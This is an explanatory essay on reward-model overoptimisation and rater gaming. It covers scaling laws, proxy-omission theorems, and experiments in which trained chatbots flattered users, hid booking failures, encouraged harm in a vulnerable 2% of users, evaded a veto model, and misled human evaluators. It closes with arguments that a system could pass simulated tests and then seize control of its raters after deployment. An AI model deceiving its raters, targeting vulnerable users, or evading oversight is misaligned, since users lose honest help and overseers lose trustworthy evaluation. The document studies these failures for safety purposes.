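The coefficient a sets how quickly the true score improves at first, and b sets how quickly the damage grows. Both depend on the reward model and the method. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers (about 6 nats), and only then ran searches of up to 60,000 answers (about 10 nats). The formula predicted the new results well, which is stronger evidence for it than if they had fitted it to those results afterwards.

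Taking a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-n gives this curve:

| KL (nats) | Options rated (n) | Gain in true score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 2.25 | 25 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 147 | 1.00 |
| 6.25 | 1,400 | 0.94 |
| 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 24 million | 0 |

The gain peaks at d = a/2b and falls to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL. The curve is fairly flat near the peak, and searching anywhere from 25 to 1,400 answers gives at least 94% of the maximum gain. A developer who is unsure where the peak lies therefore gives up little of the gain by stopping early.

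The peak for reinforcement learning is harder to locate because it moves a long way when the ratio of a to b changes slightly. The formula puts it at e^(2(a/b − 1)) nats, which is 7.4 nats at a ratio of 2 and 20 at a ratio of 2.5. The same change moves the best-of-n peak only from 1 nat to 1.6. The reinforcement-learning formula also doesn't hold very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

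Larger reward models had smaller values of b, so optimising against them improved results more before making them worse. Training reward models on more comparisons also helped, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were little better than chance. Gao and colleagues also compared language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model started with a higher true score and gained less from optimisation. Its true score peaked at almost the same KL, so the more capable model did not exploit the rating any sooner in this experiment.

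Adding a KL penalty made training settle earlier, much as stopping the run would have, and did not improve the true score at a given KL. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also calculated the benefit of retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons during a run. Dividing the run into k rounds should add b × d × ln k to the gain if a and b stay the same from round to round, an assumption they did not test.

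The pattern also appears in systems without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a chatbot directly on people's choices, using GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for true value. The reinforcement-learning formula again fitted the results, with half the typical error of a simple quadratic curve.

### Errors that depend on quality

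Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Kwa and colleagues add the more general explanation that the reward model's errors are not independent of true value. Light-tailed errors guarantee improvement only when they are independent of true value.

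They construct a case in which raters judge very good and very bad answers perfectly but are erratic about mediocre ones. True value is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The rating error is zero except for answers within one standard deviation of the mean, where it is normal with a standard deviation of 2. These errors have light tails and average zero at every level of quality. The 37% of answers rated at least 1 have an average true value of 0.74. The answers rated at least 4, just under 2% of the total, average only 0.32, because nearly all of them are mediocre answers that raters overestimated.

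*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) contains an example small enough to work through completely. A model can give three answers to a question:

| Answer | Probability | True value | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Fair | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Poor, but appealing | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Without selection, the average true value is 0.74. Best-of-4 raises it to 0.84, because the four samples usually include the good answer but not the appealing one. With best-of-20, the appealing answer has a one-in-three chance of turning up, and the average falls to 0.73, slightly worse than with no selection. With best-of-300, it is 0.40. Across the model's ordinary output, the correlation between rating and true value is 0.88, so a developer who checked the rating on a sample of ordinary answers would find it excellent and might never see the appealing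 answer that lowers the average under heavier selection.

### Four possible shapes

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) studied when stronger selection for high ratings makes true value rise and then fall, and when it produces another pattern. The result depends on how true value changes from the worst-rated options to the best-rated, particularly at the two extremes.

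| Among the lowest-rated options, a higher rating goes with | Among the highest-rated options, a higher rating goes with | As selection gets stronger, true value |
|---|---|---|
| Higher value | Higher value | Rises throughout |
| Higher value | Lower value | Rises, then falls |
| Lower value | Higher value | Falls, then rises |
| Lower value | Lower value | Falls from the start |

The calculus professors at the Air Force Academy seem to belong in the last row, since those with better evaluations had students who did worse in later courses. In the second row, even choosing the better-rated of two options may be past the peak if the reversal comes low enough in the ranking.

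Best-of-n can have more than one turning point, although Khalaf and colleagues also state that it has at most one for any bounded true value. Suppose the lowest-rated half of answers are useless, the next 49% are useful, the answers above those are flattering but useless, and the top one in 10,000 are useful. The winner is useful 92% of the time with best-of-5, 6% of the time with best-of-500 and 99% of the time with best-of-50,000. A limit of one turning point is guaranteed only if true value changes direction no more than once along the ranking. This may well be the usual case, but a developer can't assume it without checking.

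Their condition for locating the peak is more useful in practice. They derive it for a softer form of best-of-n, which picks among the candidates at random but favours those with higher ratings. True value peaks when rating and true value are no longer correlated among the options the process currently delivers. The correlation among the original options can still be high at that point, as it was in the three-answer example. A check on the rating therefore has to use outputs from the optimised system and be repeated as the pressure increases.

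The true score can level off even when it is not yet near its peak. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that training can stall when a reward model gives a poor answer a mediocre score instead of a low one. If that score is still above the model's current average, training moves the model towards the poor answer, and the model may stay there for a while before it reaches a better one. The true score would then stop rising even though the reward model still gives the best answer the highest score. A developer who mistook this plateau for overoptimisation would stop training too early.

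### How much optimisation the data can support

A developer can fit Gao's coefficients only after measuring part of the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, looked for a limit that depends on something known beforehand, the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. They assume that the true values of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL budget in nats, and p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. They proved that

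gain ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM)).

The proof combines two limits. First, moving K nats away from a model that has no information about true value can raise the average of a normal distribution by at most σ√(2K), however good the information used. Second, that information is limited. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the data give no reason to expect any other answer to be better or worse than average. At most, a system could use the data to find the best of those 2pM answers, and the expected value of the best of that many normal draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

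Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend a KL budget of about ln(pM). A smaller budget wastes information that the developer has paid for, and a larger one adds risk without raising the possible gain. If p is 1% and there are 30,000 comparisons, the recommended budget is 5.7 nats and the gain can't exceed 3.6 standard deviations. With ten times as many comparisons, the budget is 8.0 nats and the limit is 4.2 standard deviations, about a sixth higher.

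Nobody knows p for a real chatbot, and Aouad and colleagues describe it as a stylised measure of how far comparisons on one prompt help with another. The formula is more useful for adjusting a budget than for setting one, because ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats whatever p is.

To test the effect of data, the researchers used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the source of true scores. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on M of its choices, with M between 600 and 300,000. For each proxy, they ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest true score at any n. With the smallest proxy, a linear fit to √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A fit to ln M explained 99.0%, and did slightly better than √(ln M) when the researchers added realistic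 noise to the choices. The results strongly support very slow growth in the peak score as data increases, but are weaker evidence for the exact form of that growth.

The bound gives the point where gains must stop, but doesn't establish when results start getting worse. Aouad and colleagues' proof uses an ideal proxy, which scores each answer at its expected true value given the comparisons. An answer that nobody has compared gets an average score. Optimising this proxy harder can't reduce the expected true value, because the scores already account for uncertainty. Results get worse only if the reward model gives high scores to answers about which it has little evidence. Better-calibrated scores could therefore make results level off instead of getting worse, even without more data.

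### Features that the rating leaves out

A rating can also be accurate about everything it covers and still omit something important. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this with a world that has several valuable features and limited resources. A person cares about all the features but gives a machine a goal that mentions only some of them.

Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives a simple example of the model, which can be pictured as a clinic. Let x be comfort, which patients rate, and y thoroughness, which they can't judge. True value is x + y, and resources limit the clinic to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, so each extra unit of either takes twice the resources of the one before. The clinic starts with x = 2 and y = 2, for a true value of 4, and sets out to maximise x. At first it can use idle resources to raise x to 4, which brings the true value to 6. After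 that it can raise comfort only by cutting thoroughness. It ends with x at about 4.25, y at zero and a true value of 4.25, so the final 6% increase in comfort wipes out nearly all of the improvement in true value.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the machine's optimisation settles at some state, every feature omitted from its score is at its minimum there. If an omitted feature were above its minimum, the machine could raise its score by reducing that feature slightly and spending the resources on a feature the score includes, so it would not have finished optimising.

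A world with those features at their minimum is not necessarily worse than the starting point. A second theorem describes when it is. For any level of true value, however low, optimisation eventually pushes true value below that level if the minimum of an omitted feature is low enough. This holds for every incomplete goal exactly when, for each level of true value, the set of feasible states at or above that level is compact. Roughly, compactness means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or below that level. *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), which contains the proofs, shows that a form of diminishing returns is sufficient. The condition is met if the value gained per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as a feature increases, and each feature's value and resource use do not depend on the other features.

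Neth objects that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the clinic satisfies it but ends up slightly better off than it began, since thoroughness can't fall below zero. The theorem guarantees a loss only if the minimum is low enough, and in a particular case it may not be. The condition is too strong because it rules out any measure of value with a lower limit. Rescaling the clinic's true value to lie between 0 and 1 doesn't change which states are better than others. Compactness then fails, but maximising comfort still leads the clinic to neglect thoroughness in the same way.

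Neth instead proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted feature is currently above its minimum and every achievable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present. Fully optimising the proxy must then leave things worse than they are now. The condition requires only a ranking of states, not a numerical scale. However, it comes close to assuming the conclusion, since it amounts to saying that nothing the rating measures could make up for completely neglecting something it doesn't. That is easy to believe for many institutions. A hospital that stopped controlling infections would not be a good hospital however much its patients liked the rooms, and the same may be true of a newspaper that neglected accuracy.

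Neither version specifies when, or at what pressure, the loss begins. Both concern a process that optimises all the way, whereas a clinic choosing among four booking systems stops long before it has traded away everything its survey omits. The theorems are most relevant to strong and extreme optimisation, where *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a theorem about outright catastrophe. For milder processes, the clinic example suggests a practical warning sign, which is that staff have no idle resources left for improving the rating. Until then, the features the survey omits need not suffer. After that, every further improvement has to take resources from something else, and staff can no longer tell from the rating whether the trade is worthwhile.

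### Simulated raters and real ones

In the experiments by Gao, Aouad and Khalaf, "true value" is the score of another model. Gao and colleagues used a model trained on human choices, and say their results leave out any difference between those choices and what people really want. They mention a robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. A reward model trained on the same feedback would have given this behaviour a high score.

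This can bias the curves in either direction. If the large model shares a weakness with the small one, such as overrating confident answers, both scores keep rising while real quality falls, so the measured peak comes too late. Gao and colleagues warn that reward models may be substantially correlated. But the large model may also misjudge the unusual answers that heavy optimisation produces, in which case some of the measured decline may not be real.

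An experiment with human choices is closer to practice but has a similar gap. Lambert's textbook describes how, in 2022, Bai and colleagues split a set of human comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They optimised a chatbot against one model and checked it with the other. After about 150,000 training samples, gains in the first model's scores stopped carrying over to the second's. The test can detect quirks of one model, but not errors that most raters share, such as preferring to hear that they were right in a quarrel.

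The curves therefore show how far one can optimise a model of approval before it stops predicting approval. Approval itself may stop tracking health, learning or good judgement much earlier, and in the calculus evaluations it did so before any selection had taken place. Finding that point requires a measure that doesn't depend on the raters' opinion. Wahi reports a case from a working system that had such a measure. A revised prompt raised the share of explanations that passed an evaluator's check from 23.1% to 80.0%, largely through the use of vocabulary the evaluator favoured, but the system's precision at identifying defects, its actual job, did not change.

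## Recognising deception and manipulation of the rater

Overoptimisation curves leave out gaming the rater. A system that talks to its rater, or acts on the rater's behalf, has many chances to change what the rater believes, sees or does before they give a rating.

In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024), a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, gives the example of a user who asks an AI to book a table at a restaurant that is already full. The AI breaks into the booking system and replaces another guest's name with the user's. The user sees a reservation and gives a thumbs-up, but would withdraw it if they learned how the AI got the reservation. In a second version, the AI never mentions that the restaurant is full and persuades the user to eat somewhere else.

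*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts such failures into four levels by what a model exploits. At the first level, the model uses flattery and padding to exploit surface features that raters like. At the second, it fabricates reasoning that looks sound. At the third, it exploits its evaluator's blind spots, for example by concealing errors. At the fourth, it tampers with the tests or records that people use to check it. Wang and colleagues expect models to move up these levels as optimisation intensifies.

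### When a false claim earns more than a true one

The incentive to lie in Tyre's argument about undetected misrepresentations can be strong. Suppose a user gives an assistant 3 out of 10 for admitting that a booking failed, 9 for a false claim of success that the user believes, and 1 for a false claim that the user sees through. If the user sees through a share c of false claims, lying gets an average rating of 9 − 8c. This is above 3 whenever c is below 75%, so even a user who catches 70% of lies would train the assistant to lie.

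Better checking changes which lies training reinforces. If the user catches 90% of clumsy lies and 20% of subtle ones, a clumsy lie earns 1.8 on average, an honest answer earns 3 and a subtle lie earns 7.4. Training then reinforces the subtle lies and removes the clumsy ones, which makes the assistant look more honest. The assistant only has to produce a subtle falsehood by chance now and then for this to begin.

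### Training on simulated thumbs-up

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training has this effect. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all their tests. In each round it talked to simulated users, and a language model playing the user rated its replies from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. Training made replies like the thumbs-up ones more likely and replies like the thumbs-down ones less likely, and the updated chatbot went into another round. This continued until ratings stopped rising, which is strong optimisation in the sense used here. The researchers then examined the version with the highest ratings, since a company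 would probably have released that one.

| Setting | What raised the rating | What the chatbot came to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as drinking or stealing | Encourage the wish and leave out the consequences |
| Booking assistance | Avoiding any mention of the error that every booking attempt produced | Claim success, discourage the booking, or carry on as if nothing had failed |
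| Advice on a risky action | The user taking the action and enjoying it | Play down the risks, so that more users took it |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with the user, however extreme the view |

In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards asked for reassurance about selling medicines taken from work. The trained chatbot called the plan "clever" and explained how to avoid notice. Both this response and the agreement on politics are extreme flattery. In the booking setting, by contrast, users could not see the failed attempt, so a false confirmation changed what they believed. In the remaining setting, the risky advice changed what users did before their later ratings.

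### Harm aimed at 2% of users

At first, all the simulated users rewarded harmful replies. Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy setting so that only some users were "gameable", meaning that a harmful reply could win their approval. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful wishes and to give everyone else appropriate advice.

The chatbot could easily tell gameable users from the others when notes about each user's character described the gameable ones as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. It also learned to use favourite colour, an arbitrary cue, when the groups differed only in that gameable users preferred red to blue. In another version, the two groups had identical opening messages, and the chatbot had to tell them apart from the conversation. With equal numbers of each, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable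 users and 20% of those with the others.

Without such cues, giving everyone harmful replies would usually lower the average rating. Suppose a harmful reply gains *a* points with a gameable user and loses *b* points with anyone else. If 2% of users are gameable, giving everyone the harmful reply raises the average rating only if *a* is more than 49 times *b*. Now suppose that 90% of gameable users and 1% of the others mention living alone. About 65% of the users who mention it are gameable, so giving the harmful reply only to them raises the average rating whenever *a* is more than about 0.54 times *b*. A manager who looked at averages would see rising ratings and good advice for almost everybody.

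### Remedies and tests that failed

The researchers first tried mixing examples from two public safety datasets into every round. Even when these made up 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting.

They then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, veto harmful conversations before training. They tried a general instruction, a list of principles, a five-point harm scale, and using the vetoed conversations as examples of what to avoid. Vetoing often helped, but no version was consistently best. In the booking setting, vetoing stopped the chatbot from claiming false successes, but the chatbot began talking users out of booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York, and the veto model missed this. In the therapy and political settings, vetoing removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still became harmful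 by learning from borderline ones that had passed.

Standard tests would not have detected the harmful behaviour. On two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language, the trained chatbots often scored about the same as the original, even when every user in training had been gameable. When only 2% were gameable, any difference disappeared. Adding safety data improved the scores but did not remove the harmful behaviour. The tests probably missed it because their questions lacked the cues that trigger it.

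Reading the chatbot's reasoning would have given only ambiguous evidence of manipulation. When Williams and colleagues had it write down its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as for the user's own good, although some passages openly proposed manipulating the user for that purpose. They caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its reply.

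### The rater can matter more than the pressure

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. A few rounds do not necessarily apply light pressure. If each round only reproduced the best-rated sixteenth of its outputs, it would apply at most ln 16, or 2.8 nats, and three rounds could reach 8.3 nats. But the experiment in which 2% of users were gameable holds the pressure constant. The same model, after the same training, gave most users appropriate advice and a few users harmful advice, because the two groups rewarded different things. Wang and colleagues' account of a climb driven by increasing pressure is therefore incomplete, since a small chatbot began concealing errors as soon as its raters could not see them and disliked hearing about them.

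Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows the effect of training on exploitable ratings but not how often real people give them. Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made the simulated users reward harm. They acknowledge that it is unrealistic for a booking tool to always fail or for risky actions to reliably turn out well. They reply that a small minority of vulnerable users would be enough to cause the problem, which seems right as far as the 2% result goes. Larger models, up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful. Conversations of up to ten turns made training unstable and did not produce clearly worse behaviour than conversations of one or two turns.

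### Real evaluators and wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on real people. They trained small models on two tasks with known right answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether the output came from the model before or after training.

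These judgements were used only to test the models, not to train them. For the reading questions, the training signal came from a reward model. One version of the reward model was trained on human judgements of similar answers, and the other on people's general preferences from a website for comparing chatbots. Programs were rewarded automatically if they passed two simple tests.

| Before and after training | Reading, reward model for this task | Reading, general reward model | Programming, automatic tests |
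|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in percentage points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Wrong answers that evaluators approved | 41% → 65% | 47% → 70% | 30% → 48% |
| Judgements that were mistaken | 43% → 59% | 41% → 48% | 31% → 46% |

The models' own accuracy barely changed. In the first column, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance at choosing between the two answers.

Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become careless. Before training, the models often argued for wrong answers with irrelevant evidence or switched sides halfway through. Afterwards, they invented more convincing quotations and statistics and kept to one line of argument. Wrong programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which those programs often passed. A detector that uses a model's internal activity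 had identified deliberately planted flaws in another model almost perfectly, but did little better than chance here.

### Was a right answer within reach?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) challenged the explanation, arguing that Wen and colleagues' training left the models little else to improve. They accept that optimising approval can create an incentive to mislead, and Carroll also co-wrote the study of simulated users.

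They found that the code cut the passages to about a tenth of their average length before the model was given them. According to GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. A model that answered every answerable question correctly and guessed on the others would have been right only about 57% of the time, compared with about 52% before training. The reward models were not given the passages, so they could judge how an argument sounded but not whether it was true.

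Chandna and colleagues then repeated the version with the general reward model, but used a newer language model, supplied the full passages and had the model reason before answering. This time accuracy rose with the reward, from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy did not fall as the reward rose. They found milder truncation in the programming task and did not retrain that model.

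They also did not repeat the study with human evaluators, so nobody knows whether the repaired model's remaining mistakes would be more persuasive. If evaluators approved 70% of those mistakes instead of 47%, they would approve a wrong answer to about 20% of all questions, compared with 24% before training, because the model would make far fewer mistakes. Users would still be better off, even though the remaining mistakes would be harder to catch.

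Wen and colleagues regard the missing information as part of the design, because real evaluators often can't check everything. This is true of many workplaces, but it makes the result narrower than the paper's title suggests. The human evaluators did approve more wrong answers, but the study supports only the claim that training improves persuasion when the model can't become more accurate and the reward can't detect accuracy. The booking experiment was similar, since no honest reply could produce a booking. Both resemble the clinic in the earlier example after it had used up its idle resources.

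### Shoppers, voters and readers

Advice about purchases creates a similar problem, because the customer judges the advice before using the product. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a shopping assistant that could see the features of three products, which the shopper could not see. Another language model played the shopper and supplied the ratings. They scored the true value to the shopper as −1 for buying a product that lacked a required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, depending on its price. As training continued, satisfaction rose but the average true value fell below zero, so shoppers would on average have done better to buy nothing. In one example, a shopper wanted an 8K television, and the trained assistant claimed that two of the three products qualified when none did.

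Competition gives sellers another reason to pursue approval. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write pairs of sales pitches, campaign statements or posts about news events. Twenty simulated people chose the text they preferred from each pair, and training made the model more likely to write texts like the winner. In the version shown below, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked the texts for harmful content.

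| Share of texts, before and after training | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches that misrepresented the product | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Campaign statements with disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Campaign statements with populist rhetoric | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Posts that encouraged harmful behaviour | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |
| Posts with disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

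Nine of the ten rates rose, mostly by small amounts. The paper's summary gives relative increases, such as 188.6% for disinformation in Qwen's posts. It also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training runs. Misrepresentation rose by 5.7% in the run that produced the 6.3% gain.

One would expect small effects, because choosing the better of two texts applies at most 0.19 nats of pressure, less than a clinic applies by choosing among four booking systems. Some of the increase may come from retraining itself rather than from selection, since Qwen's misrepresentation rose most, from 0.9% to 1.4%, in a run that hardly changed its sales.

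El and Zou also showed real people pitches from Llama before and after training. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. Training therefore made the pitches more appealing to real people as well as to simulated buyers, but the comparison doesn't show whether false claims caused the gain. One such claim was that a watch case was silicone, when the product description named no material.

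### Legal style without legal answers

Accuracy fell much further in an experiment that used an automatic score and no human rater. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions. They rewarded it for citations, legal jargon and length, which a lay reader might take for expertise, but not for being correct. On 320 test questions, the average answer grew from 107 to 193 words and accuracy fell from 50%, the level of chance, to 7%.

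Nearly all of the fall came from missing answers. The model was supposed to finish with a line saying yes or no, and the share of responses with that line dropped from 90% to 11%. The model could write at most 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the score rewarded responses longer than that. Many responses may have hit the limit before reaching that line, and Sahoo and Shenk say they can't yet tell whether this or a learned tendency to avoid answering was the cause. When the trained model did answer, it was right 66% of the time, up from 56% before training, but it gave only about 35 answers. On a smaller test, it was right in one of five.

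The study is good evidence that rewarding style can ruin a useful system, but weak evidence about deception, because no human read and approved the responses. It also gives reason to be careful with KL figures. Early in training, accuracy on 84 questions fell from 50% to 33% while the logged KL was only 0.007 nats. By the bound given earlier, a KL that small allows average accuracy to change by at most six percentage points. Either chance exaggerated the fall, or the logged figure is an average per token and the KL for a whole answer was far larger. A developer who mistook a per-token figure for a whole-answer figure could set a KL limit a hundred times too loose.

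### Approval from real users

None of these experiments trained a model on live ratings from real users. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 did include such ratings, and the failure OpenAI described was flattery. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found evidence that users also reward more serious influence. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, looking for ones that could distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgements, or lead them to act against their values. The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

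In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users sent personal messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". A reward model that Anthropic had trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes gave the riskier reply the higher score.

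The ratings are real, but the study is observational and covers only users who chose to give feedback. It can't show that training on approval caused the risky replies. Sharma and colleagues also accept, as a possible explanation, that some people want to hand a decision over and are content with the result.

### Signs to look for

The most direct sign is that ratings rise while checked accuracy stays the same or falls. This can be innocent, since people may reasonably prefer a clearer answer that is no more accurate. It is more informative to check whether raters approve more of the wrong answers, as Wen and colleagues did. The check needs enough cases, because at around 50% accuracy, two separate samples of 250 answers can differ by nearly nine percentage points by chance. It also has to measure something the rating doesn't reward. Sahoo and Shenk designed a score to warn them when style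 was replacing substance, but it depended mostly on length. Training was already pushing length to its limit, so the score soon stopped distinguishing good responses from bad ones.

A second sign is that the model tells some users about a risk but not others with the same problem. Some differences between users are legitimate, as when a chatbot explains a drug differently to a nurse and to a patient. A tester can send the same request with different user profiles, drawn from the training data so that they contain whatever cues the model has learned. Random sampling is a poor substitute because, if 2% of users receive harmful advice, a sample of 100 conversations will include two such users on average and none 13% of the time.

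Testers can also look for manipulation itself. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments on public policy, finance and health with people in the United States, Britain and India. The researchers measured how often a model used manipulative tactics separately from whether people's beliefs and actions changed. Both measures are necessary because an obvious tactic may persuade nobody, and people can change their plans without being manipulated, for example after a casual remark about the weather.

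The third sign is that raters lower their ratings after seeing the outcome. A company can ask for a rating at the end of a conversation, show the person what happened, and ask again. Some disappointment is bad luck, but a drop that grows from one version of the system to the next is a warning sign. Liang and colleagues used this idea in training by showing the simulated shopper a simulated outcome before asking for a rating. True value then rose along with satisfaction, and the method also did better in a study with human participants. Rating after the outcome works best when results arrive soon and are hard to dispute, such as whether a television has the right screen. It would help less with the scratch-card addict, whose next few tickets might win.

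## Testing the argument that extreme optimisation of ratings is catastrophic

The chatbots in those experiments could influence their raters only through what they wrote. Under extreme optimisation, a system could also control the cameras people use to watch it, the software that records their ratings, or the people themselves. The argument that this would be catastrophic rests on reasoning about what such a system would do.

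The claim about raters' predictable errors that Tyre questioned is item 20 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. The best model of people's ratings would include those errors, so it would correctly predict high ratings for the situations that cause people to err. A system that perfectly maximised the ratings would seek out those situations, and Yudkowsky concludes "that kills them". A more accurate model would make things worse, because the system could use it to find the errors more reliably.

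A reader commenting on *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, the dialogue between Tyre and Wentworth, gives the example of asking people how much they would spend to save one child from leukaemia. Most, the commenter says without citing a survey, will answer that there is no limit. They don't mean this literally, but a machine that learned from their answers might act as if they did. The example shows how an error that people consider harmless in conversation could be dangerous as an instruction.

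Yudkowsky adds in item 18 of his list that a system can get high ratings by deceiving, corrupting or replacing the people who give them. A high rating then doesn't guarantee that anyone wanted what happened.

The catastrophe Yudkowsky means is death on a vast scale. *AGI Ruin* would count a powerful AI as a success if it did a world-changing task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. An objection therefore needs to show only that many people would probably survive, not that maximising ratings would go well.

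### The steps of the argument

Item 20 describes what would happen if a system perfectly maximised ratings, but not how a system would come to do so. Wentworth fills in the missing steps, which have very different kinds of support.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| In some training cases, ratings differ from true value | Observed, as with the hidden booking errors |
| In those cases, pursuing ratings earns more than pursuing true value | True by definition if ratings are the reward |
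| Training therefore produces a system that aims at the rating process | Argued, and disputed |
| The system keeps this aim when it becomes far more powerful | Argued, and disputed |
| It secures perfect ratings by controlling what raters see, the raters or the record | Argued, though AI agents have altered the tests used to score their code |
| People lose nearly everything else they value, including their lives | Argued, with a theorem about a simplified case |

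The form of the takeover depends on what the system takes the rating process to be. Besides the mechanical suits and the database full of approvals, Wentworth describes a system that aims to please a hypothetical person who looks at snapshots of the world. This system would perfect whatever a camera would see at the chosen places and times, and use the rest of the universe to do so.

Extinction needs a separate argument, because a system that needs living people to press buttons has a reason to keep them alive, however miserably. The suits would therefore not kill the raters. But people might switch the system off or change its reward, and Yudkowsky argues that a sufficiently powerful system would kill everyone to keep permanent control of its reward button. This assumes that the system's objective includes ratings far into the future and that it could win such a conflict.

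### Knowing what people want without pursuing it

Tyre asked whether an AI could learn what happiness is from a trillion examples, including picnics, camping trips and rainy days with a book. The AI's concept would be fuzzy, but so is a person's, and enough examples might settle everything that matters. Tyre wouldn't mind if the AI preferred people who ran as software. It would be horrible if the AI filled the world with unconscious imitations of people having fun, but perhaps a trillion examples would rule that out.

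Wentworth objected that being unsure what one means is different from being content with any interpretation. If Alice asks Bob for a "flurgle", which might be a chair, a petunia or a volcano, a petunia may not satisfy her. Tyre replied that training gives the machine far more guidance than one undefined word, and is more like a million rounds of twenty questions.

They disagreed less about this than it might seem. Wentworth expects a capable AI to learn a roughly human concept of happiness, even without labelled examples, and thinks a system that aimed at that concept might turn out all right. But the AI would also have a concept of the process that produces its ratings. Whenever the two conflicted in training, aiming for high ratings would be rewarded more than aiming for happiness, so training would produce an AI that understands what people want but plans for high ratings instead.

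Tyre had earlier considered removing the incentive to deceive raters by having people rate a fixed collection of descriptions, taken from fiction or news reports, and never the AI's own output. But Tyre soon saw that a system trained against the resulting reward model would learn to exploit that model instead.

### Would training punish a takeover?

Training ought to discourage the behaviour in these stories. If developers place an AI in a simulation and it locks the simulated raters into suits, the real raters will mark it down severely. Tyre thought that if a system still did this after training, the training had failed altogether.

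Wentworth replied that a system with a detailed model of its own training would know about the simulation. It would predict that attacking the simulated people would earn a bad rating from the real people outside, so it would leave the simulated people alone. After deployment, it would predict that controlling the real raters would earn perfect ratings, so it would take control of them. Training would have reinforced the reasoning behind both decisions. The system would not need to plan a deception or care about anything beyond its task.

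This is a good reason to treat success in a simulation as weak evidence, because a system that cares about people and one that cares about ratings would both pass. But the argument doesn't establish which one would result from training. Suppose raters make mistakes in 100 of 10,000 training cases. The two systems do equally well in 9,900 cases, and the one that aims at ratings does better in the remaining 100. This advantage is consistent but small, and predicting what raters will think takes more computation than following a rule against hurting people.

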